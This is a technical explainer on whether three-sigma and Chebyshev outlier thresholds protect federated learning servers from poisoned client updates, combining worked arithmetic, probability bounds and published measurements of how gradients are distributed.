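# Three-sigma and Chebyshev outlier thresholds against poisoned training updates

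## Outlier thresholds on training updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many computers, called clients, without collecting their data. Each client computes an update to the model from its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates. The server never sees the data, so it cannot easily check what it receives, and some clients may send numbers meant to damage the model. A common defence discards any number that lies more than a few standard deviations from the mean. Designers usually justify the cut-off by the three-sigma rule, which Chinese engineers call the Pauta criterion, or by Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. Both concern the spread of a quantity that nobody is manipulating, so it is less clear what they guarantee when an attacker supplies some of the numbers.

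### One round of training

*A Privacy Robust Aggregation Method Based on Federated Learning in the IoT* (2023) describes the usual round of training. Each client downloads the current model, computes an update and sends it to the server, which combines the updates and changes the model. Rounds repeat until the model reaches a set accuracy or a set number of rounds has passed. An update is a list of numbers, which may be a gradient, measuring how the model's error changes with each parameter, or a change in the parameters themselves. Each position in the list, called a coordinate, corresponds to one parameter. Two coordinates are enough to follow the arithmetic, although real models can have millions.

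Suppose that five clients train a model whose two parameters stand at 1.00 and 2.00, and that they send these changes:

| Client | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| E | 0.09 | −0.19 |

The server averages each column, gets 0.10 and −0.20, and moves the parameters to 1.10 and 1.80. The method for combining many updates into one is called the aggregation rule, and the mean is the standard choice. Its usual form, called FedAvg in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), gives more weight to clients with more data, but this example weights all clients equally.

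If client E sends 100 in the first coordinate instead of 0.09, the average becomes 20.08 and the parameter jumps from 1.00 to 21.08, although the other four clients agree to within a few hundredths. A small value can also do harm. If E can work out that the other four values add up to 0.41, sending −0.91 brings the average to exactly −0.10, which reverses the honest step. Knowing that sum lets E set the average to any value. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) attributes this weakness to the mean weighting every update equally.

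E sent a poisoned update, meaning one that an attacker has chosen to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. The broader term Byzantine client covers any client that may send anything, through fault or malice. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, allow such clients to know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and to collude. Other authors test against much milder attacks. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, for instance, a Byzantine client adds random noise to its genuine update. A defence that removes noise may still fail against a client who knows the cut-off, so it matters which attacker an experiment used.

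The attacker share ε is the fraction of a round's values that the attacker supplies. With one attacker among five clients, ε is 0.2. Defences normally assume that attackers are a minority. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025), for example, requires 2 + 2f < n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine clients, which allows at most eight attackers among twenty clients.

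A server can protect itself by replacing the mean with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each column, which is 0.11 in the poisoned example. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If it drops one value at each end, it also gives 0.11, but it discards C's honest 0.08 along with E's 100, and it would discard two values even in a round with no attacker. A threshold filter removes only values that lie far out, so it may remove nothing. It also does not require the server to specify the number of attackers in advance, unlike Krum, a well-known rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours. These advantages help explain why designers keep returning to threshold filters.

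### The three-sigma rule

The mean μ of n values is their sum divided by n. The standard deviation σ measures how far the values typically lie from the mean:

σ = √( Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / (n − 1) )

Some authors divide by n instead of n − 1, which makes little difference unless n is small. For the five honest values in the first coordinate, μ is 0.10 and σ is about 0.016.

The three-sigma rule rejects any value x for which |x − μ| > 3σ. More generally, a filter can reject values for which |x − μ| > kσ, where k is the threshold multiplier. Data analysts often call this sigma clipping. *Robust Chauvenet Rejection* (2023) describes it as the most widespread way of rejecting outliers, but raises the question of how to choose k. The usual argument for k = 3 is that a normally distributed quantity falls within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Three-sigma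 rule* gives the corresponding rule of thumb that values further out are practically impossible.

*误差分析* ("Error Analysis"), an engineering textbook from Tsinghua University Press, applies the procedure to fifteen repeated readings of one quantity. Fourteen lie between 10.39 and 10.44, and one is 10.31. The mean is 10.41 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so the cut-off is 0.096 from the mean. The textbook discards the low reading, which is about 0.10 away, and recalculates with the other fourteen. The standard deviation drops to about 0.0175, and no other reading falls outside the narrower limits.

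The textbook calls the rule 拉依达准则 or, alternatively, the "3σ criterion". Engineering papers in English generally write "Pauta criterion", as *Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbine Generators Based on Stacking Integration Algorithm* does, but the spelling varies. *Research on a Seepage Monitoring Model of a High Core Rockfill Dam* uses "Puata", and *An Integrated Method for Tunnel Health Monitoring Data Analysis and Early Warning* uses "Pailda". The textbook does not explain the name's origin.

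In all these uses the outliers are accidents. The textbook attributes gross errors to broken instruments, careless operators and strong outside interference, and it advises taking further readings, changing the method or replacing the instrument before discarding anything. For small numbers of readings, it also describes the rule as less reliable than Grubbs' criterion, whose cut-off depends on the number of readings. *A Pulse Signal Preprocessing Method Based on the Chauvenet Criterion* rules out the Pauta criterion altogether for small numbers of signals. A federated server often has few clients in a round, and it cannot inspect them as an engineer would inspect an instrument. More importantly, a Byzantine client, unlike a faulty instrument, can adjust its error to suit the cut-off.

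"Three-sigma rule" is also the name that *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) uses for a theorem about how rarely a random variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. The theorem is easy to confuse with the filtering procedure. People who filter data by the rule also infer that a value that would be rare under honest conditions probably did not arise under them, and this inference is not part of the theorem.

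### Filtering coordinates or filtering clients

A server can apply the rule to each coordinate separately. It collects all the clients' values for one coordinate, computes their mean and standard deviation, discards the values outside the limits, and moves on to the next coordinate. The server may therefore discard a single number from a client's update and keep the rest. *PROFL* (Zhong and Wang, 2023) uses a filter of this type. With twenty clients and a million parameters, the server tests twenty million values separately in every round.

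A score filter reduces each client's update to one number, such as its distance from the other updates, and looks for outliers among those numbers. It keeps or discards each update as a whole. *A Privacy Robust Aggregation Method Based on Federated Learning in the IoT* applies the three-sigma criterion to approximate distances between pairs of clients' updates and adds up the updates that remain. The multiplier can be set to a value other than three. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) calls coordinate filtering "dimension-wise" and the filtering of whole updates "vector-wise". It also gives one reason why earlier systems that encrypt updates tended to filter whole updates: the comparisons needed for coordinate filtering take a lot of computation on encrypted numbers.

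A coordinate filter is better suited to detecting a large change in a few parameters, and a score filter to detecting a small change spread over all of them. Suppose updates have a million coordinates and any two honest clients differ by about 0.01 in each. The Euclidean distance between two honest updates, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10. If an attacker copies an honest update and adds 5 to one coordinate, the distance to the other clients rises only to about 11.2, but that coordinate is off by 500 times the usual difference. If the attacker instead adds 0.01 to every coordinate, no single value stands out, but the distance grows to about 14. An argument that supports the threshold rule for one filter does not automatically support it for the other, since a million raw coordinates and twenty distances need not follow similar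 distributions.

### Where the mean and standard deviation come from

The three-sigma rule doesn't specify which data the server should use to compute the mean and standard deviation. Most three-sigma filters compute both from the same updates they are testing, which gives a self-estimated threshold. In the example, the server therefore includes E's value of 100 in the mean and standard deviation it uses to test that value. Statisticians knew of this problem long before federated learning. *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection* (2018) warns that both quantities are easily "contaminated by the very outliers they are being used to reject". In the textbook readings, which are a mild case, one bad value nearly doubled the standard deviation.

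A trusted threshold takes its centre and scale from a source that the attacker cannot influence. If the server knew from such a source that honest values in the first coordinate have mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.016, the limits would be 0.052 and 0.148 no matter what E sent. Such a source is hard to find. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the server computes a gradient from its own data and drops client updates that point too far away from it. FLTrust, as *FedGuard* (2025) describes it, similarly compares the clients with a model that the server has trained on clean data. *GShield* (2025) needs no clean dataset but relies on an initial trusted phase to learn what benign gradients look like. None of these is strictly a three-sigma filter, but they show that a trusted reference requires either suitable data on the server, which federated learning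 was supposed to make unnecessary, or a period in which the server can be confident that nobody is attacking.

Some designs still set the threshold from the clients' own values but use different statistics. *TinyGuard* (2026) gives each client an anomaly score and sets the threshold from the median of the scores and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. A minority of attackers cannot inflate the MAD without limit, but their scores still contribute to it. The threshold is therefore harder to move, but it is not trusted in the sense above.

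### Three different promises

People who recommend a three-sigma filter may expect it to reject few honest values, to reject the poisoned ones, or to keep the combined update close to the honest mean, which is the average the server would have obtained from the honest clients alone. The last of these matters most for the model.

Probability theory directly supports only the claim that these thresholds keep most honest values. A normal variable stays within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker limit for a much larger class of distributions. Neither result covers values chosen by an attacker. Zhong and Wang write that the Pauta criterion "accurately rejects outliers and preserves benign value", and they support both halves of the claim by saying that submitted gradients are approximately normal. If that is right, most honest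 values should survive, but there is still no reason to expect an attacker's values to fall outside the limits, because the attacker does not have to draw them from a normal distribution or any other.

A filter can succeed at keeping honest values or at catching poisoned ones while failing at the other. With a very large k, it keeps every honest value but catches almost no poisoned ones. A filter that discards everything catches every poisoned value but leaves the model nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues similarly point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to attackers but useless. Even a filter that catches every poisoned value can still produce a bad average if it also removes honest clients whose data are unusual.

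Conversely, a poisoned value can pass the filter and do little harm. Suppose the server uses the trusted limits of 0.052 and 0.148, and E sends 0.06. The value passes, and the average of the five clients is 0.094 instead of the 0.1025 that the four honest clients alone would have given. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on how many attackers push in the same direction, how wide the limits are, and how the shifts affect the model over many rounds. Yin and colleagues warn that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can cause a significant loss of performance even when few machines send them. Counting rejected attackers is therefore no substitute for measuring the combined update. The following sections test each of the three promises separately.

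## Probability theorems: what Chebyshev's inequality promises about honest updates

The expectation that a three-sigma filter keeps most honest values is the one with a theorem behind it, and the proof is short. Let X be the value that an honest client sends for one coordinate, and suppose the server knows its true mean μ and standard deviation σ. Chebyshev's inequality is

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

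To prove Chebyshev's inequality, we can measure X in standard deviations from its mean by writing Z = (X − μ)/σ. The average of Z² is then 1. Every outcome with |Z| ≥ k has a Z² of at least k², so the total probability of these outcomes can't exceed 1/k², or they alone would push the average above 1. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, describe the same proof as squaring both sides and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Bienaymé published the result in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867.

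The proof uses only the mean and variance of X, so the bound also covers some odd distributions. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) note in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* that equality holds only when |Z| is always 0 or k. For k = 3, that means X equals its mean with probability 8/9 and otherwise lies exactly three standard deviations above or below it. A similar distribution could occur in training. If a parameter matters only to clients whose data contain a rare word, most clients will send zero for it and a few will send large values.

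### Tighter bounds from stronger assumptions

A score filter usually needs to test only one side, because an update that lies unusually close to the others is not suspicious. Cantelli's inequality covers this case:

P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Ion and colleagues' proof of Cantelli's inequality takes one more step than the proof of Chebyshev's. Here Z is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean. Whenever Z ≥ k, (1 + kZ)/(1 + k²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The average of that square is 1/(1 + k²), so the probability that Z ≥ k is at most 1/(1 + k²). At k = 3 the bound is 10%. Adding the bounds for the two sides would give 20%, which is weaker than Chebyshev's 11%, so Cantelli's inequality doesn't help a filter that tests both.

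Assuming that the distribution has a single peak gives a larger improvement. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then reduces Chebyshev's bound to 4/(9k²) for any k above about 1.63. At k = 3 this is 4/81, or about 4.9%, which Pukelsheim treats as the three-sigma rule. The bound is lower because a single-peaked distribution cannot have an isolated lump three standard deviations from the mean. In the worst case, about 85% of the probability sits at the mean and the other 15% is spread evenly within 4.5 standard deviations of it, so a third of that 15% lies more than three standard deviations away. Clients that fall into two groups with different data may produce two peaks, and then only Chebyshev's 11.1% applies.

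| Assumption about honest values | Largest share outside the limits at k = 3 | k that guarantees at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance (Chebyshev) | 11.1% | 10 |
| Finite variance, one side tested (Cantelli) | 10% | 9.95 |
| Finite variance and a single peak (Vysochanskij–Petunin) | 4.9% | 6.67 |
| Normal distribution | 0.27% | 2.58 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 41. A designer who uses the 0.27% figure has to defend the assumption of normality. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 11.1%, but it still requires a finite variance, which real updates may not have.

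Raising k to 10 lowers Chebyshev's bound to 1%, but it also widens the range of values an attacker can send without being rejected. In the five-client example, the trusted limits ran from 0.052 to 0.148 at k = 3. At k = 10 they run from about −0.06 to 0.26, so client E could send a negative value, opposite in sign to every honest one, and still pass.

### When the server has to estimate the mean and standard deviation

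A server rarely knows μ and σ. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, warn that putting sample estimates into Chebyshev's formula can give unreliable results when the estimates are poor. John Saw, Mark Yang and Tse Chin Mo published a version for this situation in 1984. Suppose N honest values have sample mean m and sample standard deviation s, and the server tests one further honest value X against them. In the notation used here, the bound that Stellato and colleagues attribute to the 1984 paper is

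P(|X − m| ≥ ks) ≤ (1/(N + 1)) × ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nk²)/(N²k²)⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. With k = 3 and ten values setting the limits, the expression inside them is 2.31, which rounds down to 2, so the bound is 2/11, or 18.2%. With twenty values it is 3/21, or 14.3%. If there are ten or twenty clients in total, only nine or nineteen values set the limits for the remaining one, and the bounds rise to 20% and 15%. As N grows, the bounds approach Chebyshev's usual 11.1%.

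Kabán's simpler version has this right-hand side:

(1/(N + 1)) × ⌊((N + 1)/N) × ((N − 1)/k² + 1)⌋

Troffaes and Basu (2019), in *A Cantelli-Type Inequality for Constructing Non-Parametric P-Boxes Based on Exchangeability*, prove a bound of this form and point out that the 1984 paper already contains it, along with a more complicated and slightly tighter one. They measure distance in units of s√(1 + 1/N) instead of s. Once the units are converted, their formula and the one in Stellato and colleagues differ only for values exactly on the limit. The simpler bound also gives 2/11 for ten values and 3/21 for twenty, but a server that relies on it should use the wider unit, which makes a threshold of three equal to about 3.15 sample standard deviations when there are ten values.

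The proof pools the tested value with the other N values. Among any N + 1 numbers, only a limited number can lie far from their mean. If the tested value is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, its chance of being one of the distant ones is at most that limit divided by N + 1. Algebra then converts the mean and standard deviation of all N + 1 values into those of the other N.

Raising the multiplier k eventually stops helping, because one number in the list can be arbitrarily extreme and has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the one under test. When twenty honest values set the limits, no k can guarantee a false-rejection rate below 1/21, or about 4.8%. To guarantee 1%, the server needs at least 99 other values and a multiplier of about 10.

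The probability is also an average over possible rounds. Troffaes and Basu caution that their one-sided version doesn't hold conditionally on the observed mean and standard deviation, and the same is true of the two-sided bound. A server that computes a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.016 therefore cannot conclude that an honest value has at most an 18.2% chance of rejection in that round. If those ten values lie unusually close together, the chance may be much higher.

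### Exchangeability, and why an attacker breaks it

The tested value is "equally likely to be any of them" if the values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The condition is weak enough that the 1984 bound holds even when the underlying distribution has no finite variance.

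An attacker's value doesn't meet the theorem's condition that every ordering of the values be equally likely. Suppose that clients A to D send values that vary around 0.10 and client E always sends 100. A list with 100 in A's place never occurs, so the orderings aren't equally likely. A more careful E that always sends 0.14 also fails the condition, because its value doesn't vary as the others do. E may also choose its value after seeing theirs. The theorem therefore gives no probability, high or low, that an attacker's value falls outside the limits.

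The failure also affects honest clients. If some of the N values that set the limits are poisoned, an honest value under test is no longer exchangeable with them, so the 18.2% bound is no longer guaranteed for that client.

Ramdas and Manole use the fact that a uniformly random reordering makes any list exchangeable, however its values arose. A server could therefore pick the client to test at random, and the bound would hold even with attackers present. But it would cover the rejection of a randomly chosen client, honest or not, so it would limit how often the filter removes attackers just as much as how often it removes honest clients.

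Honest clients can also differ systematically from one another. A hospital that treats a rare disease may send an unusual value in every round. If the server draws clients at random from a large pool, the 11.1% bound can hold for the pool as a whole even if the filter rejects this hospital every time it takes part.

### False rejections across thousands of coordinates

A coordinate filter repeats the test for every parameter, so even a small error rate produces many errors. A linear classifier that sorts images of 28 × 28 pixels into ten classes has 7,850 parameters. If honest values are normal and the server knows their mean and standard deviation, the filter will reject an average of about 21 honest values (7,850 × 0.0027) from each client in each round, or about 424 across twenty honest clients. Correlation between the coordinates doesn't change these averages, because expected counts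 add up regardless. The average per client could be as high as 388 under the single-peak assumption and 872 under Chebyshev's inequality.

If the server discards only the numbers outside the limits, a client loses 0.27% of its update. If it instead discards the whole client whenever any coordinate falls outside the limits, almost no clients remain, because an honest client with independent normal coordinates would pass all 7,850 tests with a probability below one in a billion. To keep the chance of any false rejection per client below 1%, the server would need a k of about 4.8 for normal values. It would need a k of 886 if it applied Chebyshev's inequality to each coordinate and added up the probabilities.

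Treating the update as a single vector doesn't improve on this. Under the inequality in Stellato and colleagues, a vector with d coordinates and a known mean and covariance has a probability of at most d/k² of lying k or more units from its mean. The units adjust for how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. With d = 7,850, a 1% bound again requires k = 886. If the server has to estimate the covariance, their result also requires at least as many samples as coordinates, which would mean thousands of clients even for this small model.

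Rejecting even a few honest values can shift the average, because the filter removes the extreme ones, and in a skewed distribution these lie mostly on one side. For example, Cantelli's inequality is exact at k = 3 when one client in ten sends a value three standard deviations above the mean, perhaps because it alone has examples of a rare class, and the other nine send values a third of a standard deviation below the mean. Even with no attacker, a filter with its cut-off just under three standard deviations removes the one client. This is within the limit the theorem sets, but it lowers the average by a third of a standard deviation.

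### Applying the inequality to scores

A sound use of Chebyshev's inequality takes the mean and variance from stated assumptions about honest clients instead of from the submitted updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes two such assumptions. The first is that an honest client's gradient on a random batch of its data has an expected squared distance of at most σ² from its gradient on all its data. The second is that this full-data gradient lies within κ of the global gradient. The squared distance is measured over the whole vector, so σ² generally grows with the number of parameters.

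Under these assumptions, Chebyshev's argument shows that an honest gradient is at least κ + kσ away from the global gradient with probability at most 1/k². The bound doesn't require normality, and σ doesn't depend on the attackers' values. A server could use κ + kσ as a trusted threshold if it knew κ, σ and the global gradient, but it needs the clients' help to find the global gradient.

The paper's method, GAS, does not use such a threshold. It randomly divides the coordinates into p groups and applies an existing robust aggregation rule to each group to get a reference vector. Each client's score is the sum of its distances from the reference vectors across all groups. GAS then averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine ones. The server therefore has to know f in advance.

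Chebyshev-type bounds help explain why adding up many small distances could separate attackers from honest clients. Suppose that in each group an honest client's distance averages 1.0 and a Byzantine client's averages 1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their distances overlap heavily in any one group. Over 1,000 independent groups, the totals average 1,000 and 1,200, each with a standard deviation of about 16. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that an honest total reaches 1,100 is at most 2.4%, and the same bound applies to a Byzantine total falling to 1,100 or below.

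That would guarantee detection, but half of the guarantee depends on the attacker. An attacker who keeps the average distance at 1.0, or makes the errors in different groups depend on one another, violates the assumptions. The inequality can bound missed attackers only if someone first supplies a mean and variance for their scores.

The convergence result of Liu and colleagues limits the damage to training even when Byzantine gradients are arbitrary. Over enough rounds, training reaches a point where the size of the gradient is close to or below an error level e. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, e² is, up to a constant, (κ² + σ²) × f²/(n − f)² multiplied by factors that depend mainly on the number of groups and the quality of the underlying robust rule. With two Byzantine clients among twenty, f²/(n − f)² is about 0.012. With eight, it is 0.44, 36 times as much. The result requires a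 robust rule that already tolerates f Byzantine clients, so the protection doesn't come from a cut-off at some number of standard deviations.

### Limiting false accusations

Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of honest clients that the server rejects, but honest clients can still make up most of the rejections. Suppose that 95 of 100 clients are honest and a filter rejects a ninth of them (ten or eleven), as Chebyshev's inequality allows at k = 3. Even if the filter also catches all five attackers, about two thirds of the clients it rejects are honest.

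The false discovery rate is the expected value of this second share. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep this rate near a chosen level α. Each client randomly splits its data into halves and sends a gradient for each half. The server computes a robust estimate of the honest mean from the first gradients, subtracts it from both of a client's gradients, and multiplies the two differences coordinate by coordinate. The client's score is the sum of these products, which the server can weight to put the coordinates on a common scale.

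For an honest client, both differences are mostly independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If poisoned data shift both halves in the same direction, the score tends to be large and positive. The negative scores therefore give an estimate of how many honest clients have equally large positive ones. ByMI chooses the smallest cut-off ℓ at which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −ℓ) / (number of scores ≥ ℓ) ≤ α

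and accuses every client whose score is at least ℓ. The rule needs neither a standard deviation of the scores nor a normal distribution.

If the honest scores are exactly symmetric around zero, the false discovery rate is at most α for any finite number of clients. Otherwise, Qian and colleagues add a term to the bound for the asymmetry. To show that this term is small, they assume that all honest data come independently from one distribution and that each machine holds the same number of samples. They also require a bounded moment of slightly higher order than the variance and a robust estimate that converges to the honest mean. Assuming a single distribution excludes clients like the rare-disease hospital, and including such clients is much of the reason for using federated learning.

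The cut-off rule also needs many clients. Its numerator is never less than 1, so at α = 0.1 the server must flag either no clients or at least ten. If a minority of twenty clients are attackers, there are at most nine of them, so any flagged group would include an honest client. Qian and colleagues illustrate the method with 150 machines, 14 of them Byzantine.

ByMI has a guarantee about catching attackers, which Chebyshev's inequality and its variants lack. Qian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ByMI identifies every Byzantine machine whose mean gradient is far enough from the honest mean, provided there are enough such machines. The required distance shrinks as each machine holds more data but grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

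The proof also models a Byzantine machine as one whose samples come from a different distribution. A client that writes its own messages could instead put the error for one half of its data into some coordinates and the error for the other half into different ones. The products would stay near zero, and so would the score, but the average of the two gradients would still be wrong.

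## Measurements: how real training updates are distributed

A filter that rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean would discard 0.27% of honest values if they were normally distributed, but Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, only limits the loss to at most 11.1%. A designer needs to know how real updates are distributed to decide which figure to rely on. Most of the direct evidence comes from gradients that researchers computed on a single pool of data, without separate clients.

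### What filter designers assume

Zhong and Wang describe gradients as symmetric, with most values in the middle, and infer that they are approximately normal, but they cite no measurement of that shape. Many symmetric distributions with a central peak have far more extreme values than a normal one, and a three-sigma rule depends on how common extreme values are. PROFL discards half the clients with a version of Krum before it applies the three-sigma rule, so with twenty clients it computes the limits from only ten values per coordinate.

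Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use a score filter. A client's score is the distance between its model and the previous global model, and the server removes clients whose scores exceed the mean by more than k standard deviations. If the scores are normal, their theorem limits the chance of removing an honest client to

e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π))

which is about 0.15% at k = 3. To support normality they appeal to the central limit theorem, which states that the sum or average of many independent quantities with finite variance is approximately normal.

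Their proof first applies the theorem to the number of parameters, as grounds for treating the difference between two large models as approximately normal. But the theorem applies to sums, and having a million parameters doesn't make any one of them normal. The squared distance is a sum over the parameters, so the argument is better there, provided that the coordinates are nearly independent. The proof also assumes that they have equal, known variances. With a million parameters, honest distances would then average about 1,000 with a standard deviation below 1, so all honest clients would be almost equally far away. Real clients are unlikely to be so uniform. *FedZMG* (2026) sampled ten clients from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and found an average of 236 examples per client with a standard deviation of 92. A client with twice the data usually takes twice as many training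 steps per pass, and may move much further from the starting model.

Han and colleagues also apply the theorem to the number of clients, suggesting that local models approach normality when there are at least 30. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Federated Averaging* (2025) uses the theorem to show that the server's combined update, an average over clients, becomes normal as the number of clients grows. But a filter tests individual clients, and adding more of them doesn't change the distribution each client's value comes from. Han and colleagues expect the rule to work with fewer than 30 clients too, and their default experiment has ten.

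The central limit theorem is more likely to apply within each client. A gradient is an average over a batch of training examples, so it should be roughly normally distributed if the batch is large enough. Researchers have tested this directly.

### The dispute over heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) looked for heavy tails in gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on one batch and the gradient on all the data. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

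They modelled the noise with α-stable distributions. The tail index α is 2 for a normal distribution, and any lower value means heavier tails and infinite variance. On CIFAR-10, the estimates of α were 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for AlexNet once it was large enough to perform well. Larger batches didn't bring the noise closer to a normal distribution.

The method estimates α by comparing the size of single values with the size of their sums. The sum of m independent α-stable values is typically m^(1/α) times as large as one value, so a sum of 2,500 values is about 50 times as large if they are normal and 2,500 times as large if α is 1. Şimşekli and colleagues put every coordinate from every batch into a single list before comparing. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, object that the method is valid only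 if the values are α-stable and the coordinates are independent with the same distribution.

In a made-up example, nine tenths of the coordinates are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, the rest are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are evenly mixed through the list. With sums of 2,500 values, the method gives a tail index of about 1.13, although every coordinate is exactly normal. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up, adds a test of whether gradients are α-stable but still estimates the index from one combined list.

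At regular points while training several image classifiers, Panigrahi and colleagues took 1,000 random batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions, and applied two standard tests of normality, Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the noise looked normal throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. These results support the central limit argument for large batches, but each projection is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, which can look normal even if many individual coordinates don't.

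### One parameter at a time

A coordinate filter compares values of the same parameter. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They froze LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, and computed its gradient on 5,000 batches. They tested the gradients across all parameters within one batch and across all batches for one parameter. The results below are for an untrained model on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. A power law is a distribution whose tails shrink slowly.

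| Values compared | Consistent with a normal distribution | Consistent with a power law |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters in one batch | 0.3% of batches | 81.8% of batches |
| One parameter across batches | 66.8% of parameters | 0% of parameters |

Xie and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the earlier findings. A histogram of one update has heavy tails largely because some parameters have much larger gradients than others. This is not a problem for a coordinate filter, because it never compares one parameter with another.

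The 66.8% pass rate is weaker support for normality than it may seem. The test wrongly rejects about 5% of normal samples, so about 95% of parameters should have passed if all were normal. For a trained model, only 56.6% passed. The pass rate also rose with batch size. On MNIST, 12.6% of parameters passed with single examples, 65.1% with batches of 100 and 75.5% with batches of 1,000.

Passing the test also reveals little about the tails. Xie and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen values at a time, and 100 normal values contain on average only 0.27 beyond three standard deviations. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) reports that, in layer-by-layer tests of AlexNet and a ResNet, the Shapiro–Wilk test classed samples consisting of one repeated value as normal. These samples occurred because the networks' activation function outputs zero for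 every negative input.

### What heavier tails do to the bounds

Heavier tails make the 0.27% figure wrong even when the variance is finite and the server knows it. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is symmetric with a single peak, much like the gradients Zhong and Wang describe, but 1.4% of it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is still within Chebyshev's bound of 11.1%. With this distribution, a three-sigma filter on the 7,850-parameter linear classifier would reject about 109 honest values per client per round instead of 21.

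If the variance is infinite, Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound, because it requires a finite σ. The finite-sample version from 1984 still holds, but the limits it applies to become erratic. The sample standard deviation normally stabilizes as the number of clients grows, but with a tail index of 1, quadrupling the number of clients would roughly double it. The limits would then widen, and an attacker could submit more extreme updates without exceeding them.

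A frozen model and a finite dataset can't produce infinite variance, because there are only finitely many possible batches. Infinite variance is an idealisation of cases where a few rare examples account for most of the spread. A server that hasn't yet received updates based on those examples will underestimate σ and may reject the first honest client that has them.

### Clients with different data

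In the experiments of Şimşekli, Panigrahi, Xie and their colleagues, all batches came from the same pool of data, whereas each federated client has its own data. In the CIFAR-100 sample in *FedZMG*, each client had 100 images, from an average of 21 of the 100 classes. Larger batches reduce the random noise within each client but not the differences between clients.

The two sources of spread add as variances. In the five-client example, a standard deviation of 0.016 gave trusted limits of 0.052 and 0.148. Suppose all of that spread is batch noise, and differences in the clients' data add an independent spread with a standard deviation of 0.05. The total standard deviation is then √(0.016² + 0.05²), or about 0.052, and the limits widen to roughly −0.06 and 0.26. The filter is working as intended, since narrower limits would reject honest clients with unusual data. But an attacker can now pass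 with a negative value, just as if the server had raised k to 10 in the original example.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) found this effect when comparing two ways of dividing a dataset among simulated clients. One, called FCJ, produces groups of clients with very similar data. The other, which the paper considers more realistic, draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ even from their nearest neighbours. Honest updates were more dispersed under the Dirichlet division, which made malicious updates harder for the trimmed mean to detect. FCJ causes a different problem for threshold rules because it can produce a distribution with multiple peaks, to which the 4.9% bound does not apply.

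### Why ten or twenty clients can't settle the question

A server would struggle to check from one round of twenty updates whether their tails are normal, because most rounds would contain no value beyond three standard deviations. Even if the server knew the true mean and standard deviation, it would see at least one such value in only about 5% of rounds if the updates were normal, and in about 24% if they followed the t distribution above.

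A round with no extreme values is weak evidence that such values are rare. If none of twenty independent values lies beyond three standard deviations, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true share is 13.9%, which is higher than Chebyshev's worst case. With ten values, the limit is 25.9%. Lowering it to 0.27% would require about 1,100 values with none beyond three standard deviations, or 56 rounds of twenty clients.

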